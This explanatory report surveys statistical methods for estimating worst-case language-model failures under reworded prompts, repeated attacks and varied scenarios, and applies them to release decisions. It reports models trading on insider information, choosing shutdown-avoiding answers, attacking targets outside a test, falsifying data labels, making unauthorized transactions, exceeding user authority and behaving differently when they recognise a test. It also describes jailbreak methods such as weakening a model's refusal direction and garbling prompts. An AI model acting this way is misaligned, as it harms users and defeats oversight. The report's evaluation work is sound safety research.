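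A small first stage is unreliable when the variants' scores are close. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, especially on small budgets. It recommends ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound, which penalizes scores based on little data. The equivalent for a worst case is to look for the variant with the lowest upper confidence bound.

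### PromptEval

The methods described so far estimate each variant's score from that variant's answers alone. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the results for a large grid of variants and questions from a small part of them. The variants are prompt templates, which are reworded or reformatted instructions that apply to every question.

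When 200 answers are spread evenly over 100 templates, each template gets only two. If every template had a true accuracy of 80%, about four of them would still have two wrong answers and score zero, so the lowest observed score would be useless as an estimate of the lowest true accuracy.

PromptEval combines information across rows and columns. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on one number for the template, $\theta_v$, and one for the difficulty of the question, $\beta_q$:

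$$P\big(s(q,v)=1\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_v-\beta_q)}}.$$

Psychologists use models of this form, known as item response theory, to score exams in which candidates answer different questions. A template that fails on two easy questions then counts as worse than one that fails on two hard ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which cells of the grid to run, so that every template and every question gets about the same number of answers.
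2. Fit the template and question parameters to the observed answers by logistic regression. The fit can also use features of a template, such as its line breaks or a numerical representation of its text, so that similar templates inform one another.
3. Estimate each template's score by combining its observed answers with the model's predictions for the questions it has not seen.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the mean, the median or any quantile.

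Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on complete grids, where they knew the true scores. One covered MMLU, with 15 open models and 100 templates. The others came from Mizrahi and colleagues and had between 136 and 259 templates per task. With 200 answers, about 1% of a task's grid, PromptEval estimated the median accurately and did much better than averaging each template's own answers. Extreme quantiles were usually hard to estimate and required more answers. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 5% quantile as a measure of the score a user unfamiliar with prompting might get. With 100 templates, that is the fifth-lowest score, and the worst variant's score is more extreme.

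The difficulty has several causes. When a template has few answers, the method relies on features it shares with other templates, which pulls the estimates for unusual templates towards the rest. A template that fails for a reason those features don't capture will look ordinary until it has enough answers of its own. The formula also assumes that a harmful template lowers the odds of success by the same factor on every question, but many of the variants in earlier sections lowered performance on some questions and raised it on others. The proof that the estimates converge to the true distribution assumes that the formula is correct. The estimates also cover only the templates in the given pool.

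The complete grids also contain selection bias. Maia Polo and colleagues report that most models had a gap of around 10 points between their best and worst templates within an MMLU subject, which has about 246 questions on average. If 100 templates were equally good, with a true accuracy of 65% and a correlation of 0.75 between their results, chance alone would produce a gap of 7 or 8 points. Much of the measured gap may therefore not carry over to new questions.

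*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) used PromptEval for a different purpose, to estimate the score of a prompt that a developer had tuned and selected. PromptEval underestimated this score when few cells were observed, and with many cells it approached the overly optimistic score obtained by selecting and scoring prompts on the same data. For a worst variant, the corresponding errors would be an overestimate with few cells and an underestimate with many. The paper's own method, SIREN, scores the selection procedure on held-out splits and resamples the questions. Its average error stayed below 0.1 points at all four budgets tested.

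Other successors change how the answers are allocated. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) repeatedly picks the prompt for which another answer would be most informative. In an experiment with model judges, this matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 81% to 88% fewer answers. The method treats prompts as unrelated and leaves sharing information between them, PromptEval's main advantage, to future work. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) also allocates unevenly, collecting more judgments for the responses whose scores vary most, which lowers the largest error in any score.

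### Forecasting the worst of many queries

PromptEval estimates scores within a fixed pool. A developer may also want to know what will happen when users send a thousand times more queries than the evaluator could test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) approached this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

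They start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability $p$ that a model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer once may still have a probability of one in a million, and these small numbers carry information that a pass-or-fail result discards. The forecast then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate $p$ for every query in the evaluation set.
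2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, which gives the probability to expect from the worst of about $n$ queries.

A straight line on this scale means that $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so extending the line gives a worst-query probability of about $10^{-2.67}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$ for 100,000.

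| Rarity of the query | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the behaviour | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Source | measured | measured | forecast | forecast |

Each query in this evaluation is unlikely to produce the behaviour in a single answer, but the forecast is that among 100,000 queries, one will produce it in about 1.7% of its answers. This forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the measured probability for the top 0.1% of queries had been 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the forecast would have been 3.9%.

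Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose probability of producing the behaviour exceeds a given level, and the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment shows it. That chance can be high even when each query is fairly safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

Tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Most measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which can be calculated exactly from the model's word probabilities. Forecasts for the worst query fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell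 curve to all the scores. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger evaluation sets improved accuracy, and with 900 queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten.

Forecasts that are too low are a safety concern because they give false reassurance. The method underestimated how bad the worst query would be 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

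In a smaller test, they estimated the probabilities by sampling at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each query and checking for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 on the probability scale. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

One of their experiments is close to a test of prompt variants. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, each giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a different role and personality, and asked the same multiple-choice questions under each. Each question had one answer that described a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. The forecasts for the worst system prompt had an average error of 0.05. On the questions where no prompt in the evaluation set had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above one half, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve, which is a modest advantage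 in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

All these forecasts assume that the evaluation queries and the later ones come from the same source. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks this assumption, and so do users who find new uses for the model. The longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on the line staying straight well beyond the range anyone has checked.

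### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Forecasts of this kind need accurate estimates of very small probabilities. Plain sampling requires many samples, because an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 answers. Even ten harmful outputs among 10,000 give a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.05% to 0.18%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model, sample from that, and correct for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ under the original model, $u(x)$ its probability under the unsafe one, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

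$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{u(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in five. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, and each counts for 0.0005 on average. The estimate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500$, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take many thousands of answers to estimate the same rate.

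Angell and colleagues make a model unsafe by changing its internal activations, for instance by weakening the direction associated with refusing. They then keep the result close to the original by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few words. This closeness matters because if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce, most runs will miss it and give estimates that are too low, even though the formula is correct on average.

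For five open models and 313 harmful requests, the method's estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Across all experiments, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 20 harmless but leading questions. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy than for false statements because sycophantic answers were rarer.

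The estimates showed that wording had large effects, which a few samples would have missed. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates is subject to selection bias, but plain sampling on the rewordings with the highest estimates confirmed that they produced harmful answers sooner.

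Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This test was easier than it sounds because a random split puts rewordings of practically every request on both sides, so the predictions covered new wordings of requests already in the 30%. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators of commercial models cannot use it. The experiments cover only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

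### Directed search

An evaluator can also search for the worst variant directly. The drop that the search finds is only a lower bound on the true largest drop, because there are usually far too many allowed variants to test them all. Ten possible synonyms at each of 20 places in a prompt make $10^{20}$ variants. Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss a behaviour by changing the wrong part of the input, or by stopping at a variant that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall.

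A search that finds no serious damage is weaker evidence about ordinary use than a random test of the same size that finds none. If 299 randomly chosen variants cause no serious damage, the evaluator can say that variants that do cause it probably make up less than 1% of the set. The evaluator can't conclude this from 299 steps of a search, because the steps are not a random sample. When a search does find serious damage, the input that caused it may be so unusual that no user would ever send it.

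Whether the largest drop found by a search is a valid lower bound on the worst case depends on how the drop is measured. A search that compares thousands of variants on the same 100 questions will favour variants that score badly on those questions by chance, so the reported drop can exceed the true largest drop. Scoring the final variant on new questions makes the bound valid again, apart from ordinary sampling error, but it does not help if the variant scores badly because the grader marks correct answers as wrong.

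### Grader errors

Grader errors accumulate in a per-question worst case, just as faulty variants do. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1% of right answers as wrong, independently each time. The mean score falls by about 1% of its value, but a question that the model always answers correctly has an 18% chance of being marked wrong on at least one of 20 variants, and so of failing in the worst case.

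*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the problem in tests of whether attacks can make a model produce harmful text. Such tests usually count an attack as successful on a request if a judge model flags any of its outputs. People relabelled 6,642 outputs, from four open models under five kinds of attack, that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the published counts they found 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text gives 78%, apparently with the two percentages swapped.)

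The judge's false positives inflated success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, which randomly garbles the characters of a prompt and collects up to 10,000 answers, had the highest success rate in one comparison. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful.

One recommendation is to collect several flagged outputs for each request. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being correct, 13 flags would be enough for 95% confidence that at least one was. But judges can consistently misread one kind of request, and then collecting more flags doesn't help. Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve this, because on several requests four other judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

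The paper's main claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, is based on a narrower sample than it appears. People labelled only outputs that the first judge had already flagged, which excludes the many plain refusals that any judge recognizes. The other judges' near-chance accuracy was measured on these harder cases, and we cannot tell from the labels how many harmful outputs the first judge missed.

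The results of Angell and colleagues depend on the same judge. It flagged Phi-4's answers to 1.0% of the requests when the model gave only its most probable answer, and at least one answer to 27.1% of them when the model answered each request 10,000 times. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in about 32,000, its errors alone would produce that 27.1%. Answers to plain requests may be much easier to judge than the distorted outputs of an attack, so the share of errors is unknown. Agreement between importance sampling and plain sampling does not help estimate that share, because both use the judge's labels.

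Sample splitting cannot remove a grading error caused by a particular variant. If a format change prevents the scoring program from reading the answers, as probably happened to Llama-3.1-8B under padding in Brittlebench, the score will be low on both halves of the data. People can catch these errors by reading the outputs behind the lowest score, which are few compared with the whole grid.

### The worst of three answers

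Some evaluators score several answers to the same prompt and keep the worst score. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on racially stereotyped descriptions of faces and then asked it unrelated questions. They sampled three answers to each question, had a judge model rate each answer's misalignment from 0 to 100, and kept the highest rating.

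Researchers varied the rank of the fine-tuning, which sets how many parameters the training can adjust. At rank 128, the average score on questions about images was 70.7 when they used the worst of three answers to each question and 55.2 when they used the mean of the three. Both averages rose with rank and were higher for questions about images than for text alone, so using the worst answer instead of the mean changed the scores but not the conclusions.

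This agreement between the average and the highest of three ratings is limited evidence about prompt variants. If ratings are roughly normal, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a gap of 15.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 18 points among answers to one question. If this variation is similar across models, the two measures differ by about the same amount for each model and must show the same trends. They would diverge if one model nearly always gave mild answers but occasionally gave a terrible one, but three answers are too few to detect this. An answer that appears 5% of the time turns up in only 14% of sets of three, and the highest of three is typically at about the 79th percentile of a model's answers.

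## What the evidence implies for checks before release

### One scenario in 37 wordings

Before releasing a model, a developer may place it in a simulated situation that gives it an incentive to break a rule, and count how often it does. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) examined how much the result depends on the scenario's wording. They used a published scenario in which a model trades stocks for a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on inside news of a merger and adds that management would be unhappy if anyone found out. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model trades on this information.

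The test compared the original text with 36 altered versions. Some changed only the names of people and companies, some changed punctuation, layout or sentence structure, and some rewrote the whole scenario. Each of seven models was run 300 times on each version. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 each had a violation rate of 0% under one wording and between 70% and 88% under another. Changing only the company name from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management raised Llama's rate from 43% to 88%. The rates for the Claude and GPT models stayed near zero under every wording.

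Selection bias can't explain ranges this wide. A violation rate measured over 300 runs has a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points, so the rates for 37 equally dangerous wordings would typically span about 12 points. Rates also varied far less across six batches of 300 runs with the original text than across the altered versions.

A check that used a single wording could have passed all three models. Zero violations in 300 runs give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but only for that wording. Running the same text more times would have made the evaluator more confident without revealing the problem.

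The study covers one scenario, so it doesn't show how common such large ranges are. Henselmans and Prinzhorn share the altered versions only on request, to keep them out of training data. One published excerpt changes minor facts, such as the size of the stock's loss, so not every version is a pure rewording.

A follow-up, Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, tested each model 100 times on each of 200 variants of the scenario. Llama 3.3 violated the rule in more than 85% of runs with the published text and almost never with 50 much shorter versions, though shortening the text may also have removed some of the pressure on the agent. Qwen 3 violated it in about 31% of runs with the published text and in almost none with much shorter or much longer versions. A single wording can therefore also make a model look worse than it usually is.

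The foundation suspects that the newer models did worst near the original wording because the published text entered their training data. However, some models whose training data predate the publication also did worst near that wording. The original researchers had reported that GPT-4 often traded on the tip. A scenario that attracts attention for eliciting bad conduct in one model may work unusually well on others, so its published wording may be closer to a worst variant than to a typical one.

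### What developers and public institutes report

Developers publish test results in system cards, which accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a simple average rate for most tests but summarizes tests of resistance to attacks in several ways. OpenAI gives the mean share of refusals, with 95% confidence intervals, for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful help. For attackers that adapt during a conversation, it counts a success only if the model avoids unsafe help in all $n$ attempts, and it plots this per-question worst case against $n$.

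Other tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. OpenAI reports the mean result per query for its own attacks. For a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, it reports the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours the attacks try to cause.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also uses Gray Swan's benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's attack success rates for one attempt and for 15. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card lists a success rate of zero for attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios.

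Public institutes also have to choose how to summarise their results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute of whether models sabotage safety research. A second model plays the user and can rewind the conversation to try another approach, so one test may have several branches. Souly and colleagues report whether each outcome occurs on the last branch, whether it occurs on any branch, and its average over all branches. If a model mentions that it is being tested, but only on the first of three branches, these values are zero, one and one third.

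| Body | Test | Summary | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompt injection, own attacks | Mean per query | not given here | 99.79% resisted |
| OpenAI | Prompt injection, Gray Swan | Any success in 15 attempts | 1,810 attacks | 8.5% |
| OpenAI | Simulated staff coding tasks | Mean | 54,218 tasks | 0.063% with a serious flag |
| Anthropic | Prompt injection, Gray Swan | Success in 1 attempt; any in 15 | not given here | 0.2%; 2.0% |
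| Anthropic | Prompt injection in browsers | Attack success rate | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| UK AISI | Sabotage of safety research | Last branch, any branch, mean of branches | 5 sets of scenarios | none confirmed |

None of these results is the score on a single worst variant. Gray Swan's measure takes the worst of 15 attempts and then averages across behaviours, so 8.5% could mean that every behaviour has an 8.5% risk, or that attackers always obtain 8.5% of the behaviours and never the rest. A developer would respond differently in each case.

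The two system cards also give different figures for the same model. Within 15 attempts, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27.0% of the time according to OpenAI and 20.0% according to the passage in Schneier on Security. Different selections of attacks or different model settings could explain the gap. A reader therefore can't safely conclude from the figures of 8.5% and 2.0% that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5.

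The number of attempts and the setting can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always have succeeded, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

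OpenAI reports the simulation result without an interval, but readers can calculate one of 0.04% to 0.09% from the reported count of 34 tasks. For the browser test, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample. However, they come from a designed test, so even this limit doesn't extend to other websites.

Outside tests of Astra by UK AISI show how much a result can depend on the instructions. The tests simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The two versions differ in meaning as well as wording, because the second tells the model more, but the first result is still relevant because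 real users also write rules with gaps.

The research organisation Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It found no false labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm they would do. Apollo had run GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times on this task, which was enough to detect the behaviour because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. With 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had only a 16% chance of seeing any false labels.

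### Which summary should decide a release

The strongest reason to use the mean is that it estimates how many failures to expect if the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's simulation comes close to real use by its own staff. OpenAI took past coding tasks, had Astra produce a new final turn for each, and used a monitoring model to flag actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, a rate that would produce about 630 in a million similar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks, so Astra's lower rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

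The mean is also stable, because one unlucky score barely changes it, and it does not rise just because the evaluator makes more attempts. If there is no limit on the variants, the worst case cannot separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, since nearly every model fails on some input. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A rule that allowed no successful attack would therefore block every model that reads outside text.

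One reason to consider the worst variant is that use changes. OpenAI warns that its simulation is a better guide to internal deployment than to external deployment, because customers bring different tasks. A wording that is rare today may become common when another company builds it into a product.

Attackers also choose their inputs. Someone who finds a phrasing that works will use it every time, so the average success rate over other phrasings does not measure that person's chance of success.

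Some failures also can't be undone. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July 2026. A low average failure rate does not help the people affected. UK AISI has named "optimising to find failures in models (while maintaining realism)" as a key next step for its sabotage tests, which amounts to a directed search for bad variants.

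Much of the disagreement comes down to how well the evaluator knows the future mix of inputs. Let $N$ be the number of queries, $w_v$ the share that use variant $v$, $f_v$ the failure rate under that variant and $c$ the cost of a failure. The expected harm is

$$H = N c \sum_v w_v f_v.$$

If the evaluator knows what share of queries uses each variant, and those shares stay the same, the weighted mean is enough to determine the expected harm. If the evaluator knows nothing about the shares, the harm could be as high as $N c \max_v f_v$, because every query might use the worst variant.

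The tail mean, which is the average failure rate over the $m$ worst variants, covers the cases between the average and the worst case. It is the highest overall failure rate possible if no variant makes up more than $1/m$ of the queries, because the worst mix then divides the queries equally among those $m$ variants. For example, a model that fails 5% of the time under four variants and 90% under a fifth has an overall failure rate of 22% if all five are equally common, at most 47.5% if none exceeds half of the queries, and at most 90% if the mix could be anything.

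The mean therefore suits decisions about routine work where errors are minor and reversible, such as choosing a model to summarize meeting notes. The tail mean suits a public service whose users phrase their requests in ways that the developer can't predict. The worst confirmed variant should matter most when a developer lets an agent move money or delete data, or publishes a model's weights, which it can't recall. For safeguards against misuse, the relevant figure is the success rate after as many attempts as an attacker can realistically make.

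### A rare variant in daily traffic

Suppose that a model answers one million queries a day and that 0.1% of them contain a variant under which it fails 60% of the time. The variant occurs in 1,000 queries and causes 600 failures a day. If the model would otherwise have answered those queries correctly, the mean failure rate rises by

$$0.001 \times 0.6 = 0.0006,$$

or 0.06 percentage points. An evaluator who tests a random sample of traffic needs about 5,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing even one of these failures.

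This increase is almost the same as the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's simulation. Astra's 34 flags could come from one badly handled kind of request or from rare slips across all kinds. The four that OpenAI describes involve different tasks, such as debugging notifications and deploying an emergency change. That is evidence against a single faulty wording as the cause, although in all four cases Astra went beyond the authority the user had given it.

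Whether 600 failures a day should stop a release depends on how much each failure costs. In the table, the new model brings in $20,000 a day more than the one it replaces, before counting these failures.

| Cost of one failure | Example | Cost per day | Release as it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | A user has to repeat a question | $30 | Yes |
| $20 | An employee has to reverse an order | $12,000 | Yes, but a fix is worth a lot |
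| $5,000 | A customer loses data for good | $3 million | No |

The break-even cost is about $33 per failure. The developer could also release the model with a filter that blocks the variant. If each query is worth 2 cents and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of other queries, the filter costs about $220 a day, or 37 cents per failure prevented. It is worth having in the cases in the second and third rows.

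Differences in how much harm failures do can also reverse a choice between two models. Model C has the weakness described above and fails on 1% of all other queries, for a total of 10,590 failures a day. Model D has no such weakness and fails on 1.1% of all queries, for a total of 11,000. Model C has the lower average failure rate, but if a failure under the variant does more than 1.7 times as much harm as an ordinary one, model D does less harm overall.

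### A testing procedure

The procedure below is inferred from the experiments in the preceding sections and from current reporting. Evidence supports its parts, but nobody has tested whether the whole procedure improves release decisions.

1. **Set thresholds by harm.** Before testing, write down the highest acceptable failure rate for each kind of harm and what will happen if a variant exceeds it.
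2. **State the variant set.** Record where the variants come from, which kinds of change they include and how many there are. Keep some of them unpublished.
3. **Screen broadly.** Run many variants on a few questions each. Run the original wording repeatedly as a control for random variation.
4. **Retest the worst variants.** Use new questions and new runs, and add fresh paraphrases of each variant. Have people read the failures to catch grading errors and changed meanings.
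5. **Report more than one number.** Give the mean, the tail mean, the worst confirmed drop with its interval, the number of variants and the number of attempts per variant.
6. **Apply the thresholds.** If the developer fixes a weakness, test the fix on variants that nobody used in developing it.

A threshold can follow directly from the harm. If the developer will accept a loss of $L$ a day from one variant, the highest acceptable failure rate is

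$$f_{\max} = \frac{L}{N\,w_v\,c}.$$

For the variant in the traffic example, a limit of $1,000 a day allows a failure rate of 5% if each failure costs $20, but only 0.02% if it costs $5,000. When attackers can choose the variant, $w_v$ should be the share of traffic they could produce, which may be much larger than the variant's share in past logs.

For the insider-trading scenario, screening all 37 versions with 20 runs each would take 740 runs, and retesting the worst five 300 times each would take another 1,500. The total of 2,240 is about a fifth of the 11,100 runs per model in the original experiment. A version with a violation rate of 88% would almost certainly reach the second stage, but one with a rate of 5% would show no violation in 20 runs 36% of the time, so a strict threshold requires more runs per version in the first stage.

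The retest should allow an inconclusive result. A wording fails if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold and passes if the upper end is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive and the wording needs more runs. To show with 95% confidence that all five retested wordings have violation rates below 1%, the evaluator needs about 460 runs of each without a violation. For a single wording chosen in advance, about 300 would be enough.

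A failed check does not have to delay a release. In OpenAI's tests of agents in simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases. With instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. The same instructions lowered Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of leaking data barely changed, at 4.5%, so leaks became its most frequent failure. Because a safeguard can change which weakness is the worst, the evaluator has to run the other tests again after adding one.

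### Cost, gaming and endless search

Testing many variants costs more than testing one, especially with agents that work for hours on each task. Setting thresholds according to harm limits the expense, because a loose threshold needs few runs. About 60 runs without a failure support a failure-rate limit of 5%, while a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A developer can reserve the larger number for severe harms and use fewer runs to check for minor, reversible errors. If it can't afford the runs that a severe harm requires, it can still withhold the dangerous permission, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment.

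A developer could also game the results by adding harmless variants or leaving out ones that would make the results worse. A shared set of variants would make reports comparable, and an outside evaluator could add a secret set that changes with each release. OpenAI already takes some similar precautions. In its fixed jailbreak tests, it took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data, and it built several alignment tests after Astra's training had ended. These precautions prevent training on the test, but they leave the choice of what to test with the developer.

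A model may still recognize a test when its variants are secret. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the mean and the worst score will both be too favourable. Tests built from real tasks reduce this risk but don't remove it. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

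A longer search for the worst variant may always find something worse, so an evaluator can fix the search budget together with the threshold. The claim then covers only the stated conditions, for instance that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds in less than 2% of scenarios. OpenAI's curve of success against the number of attempts is more informative than any single point on it, because readers can pick the number that matches the attackers they expect. For ordinary use, a developer who can tolerate serious damage from up to 1% of variants can reasonably stop after testing 300 randomly drawn variants and finding no such damage. If the harm is so severe that 1% is too many, the developer needs either a larger sample or a safeguard that works even when the model fails.
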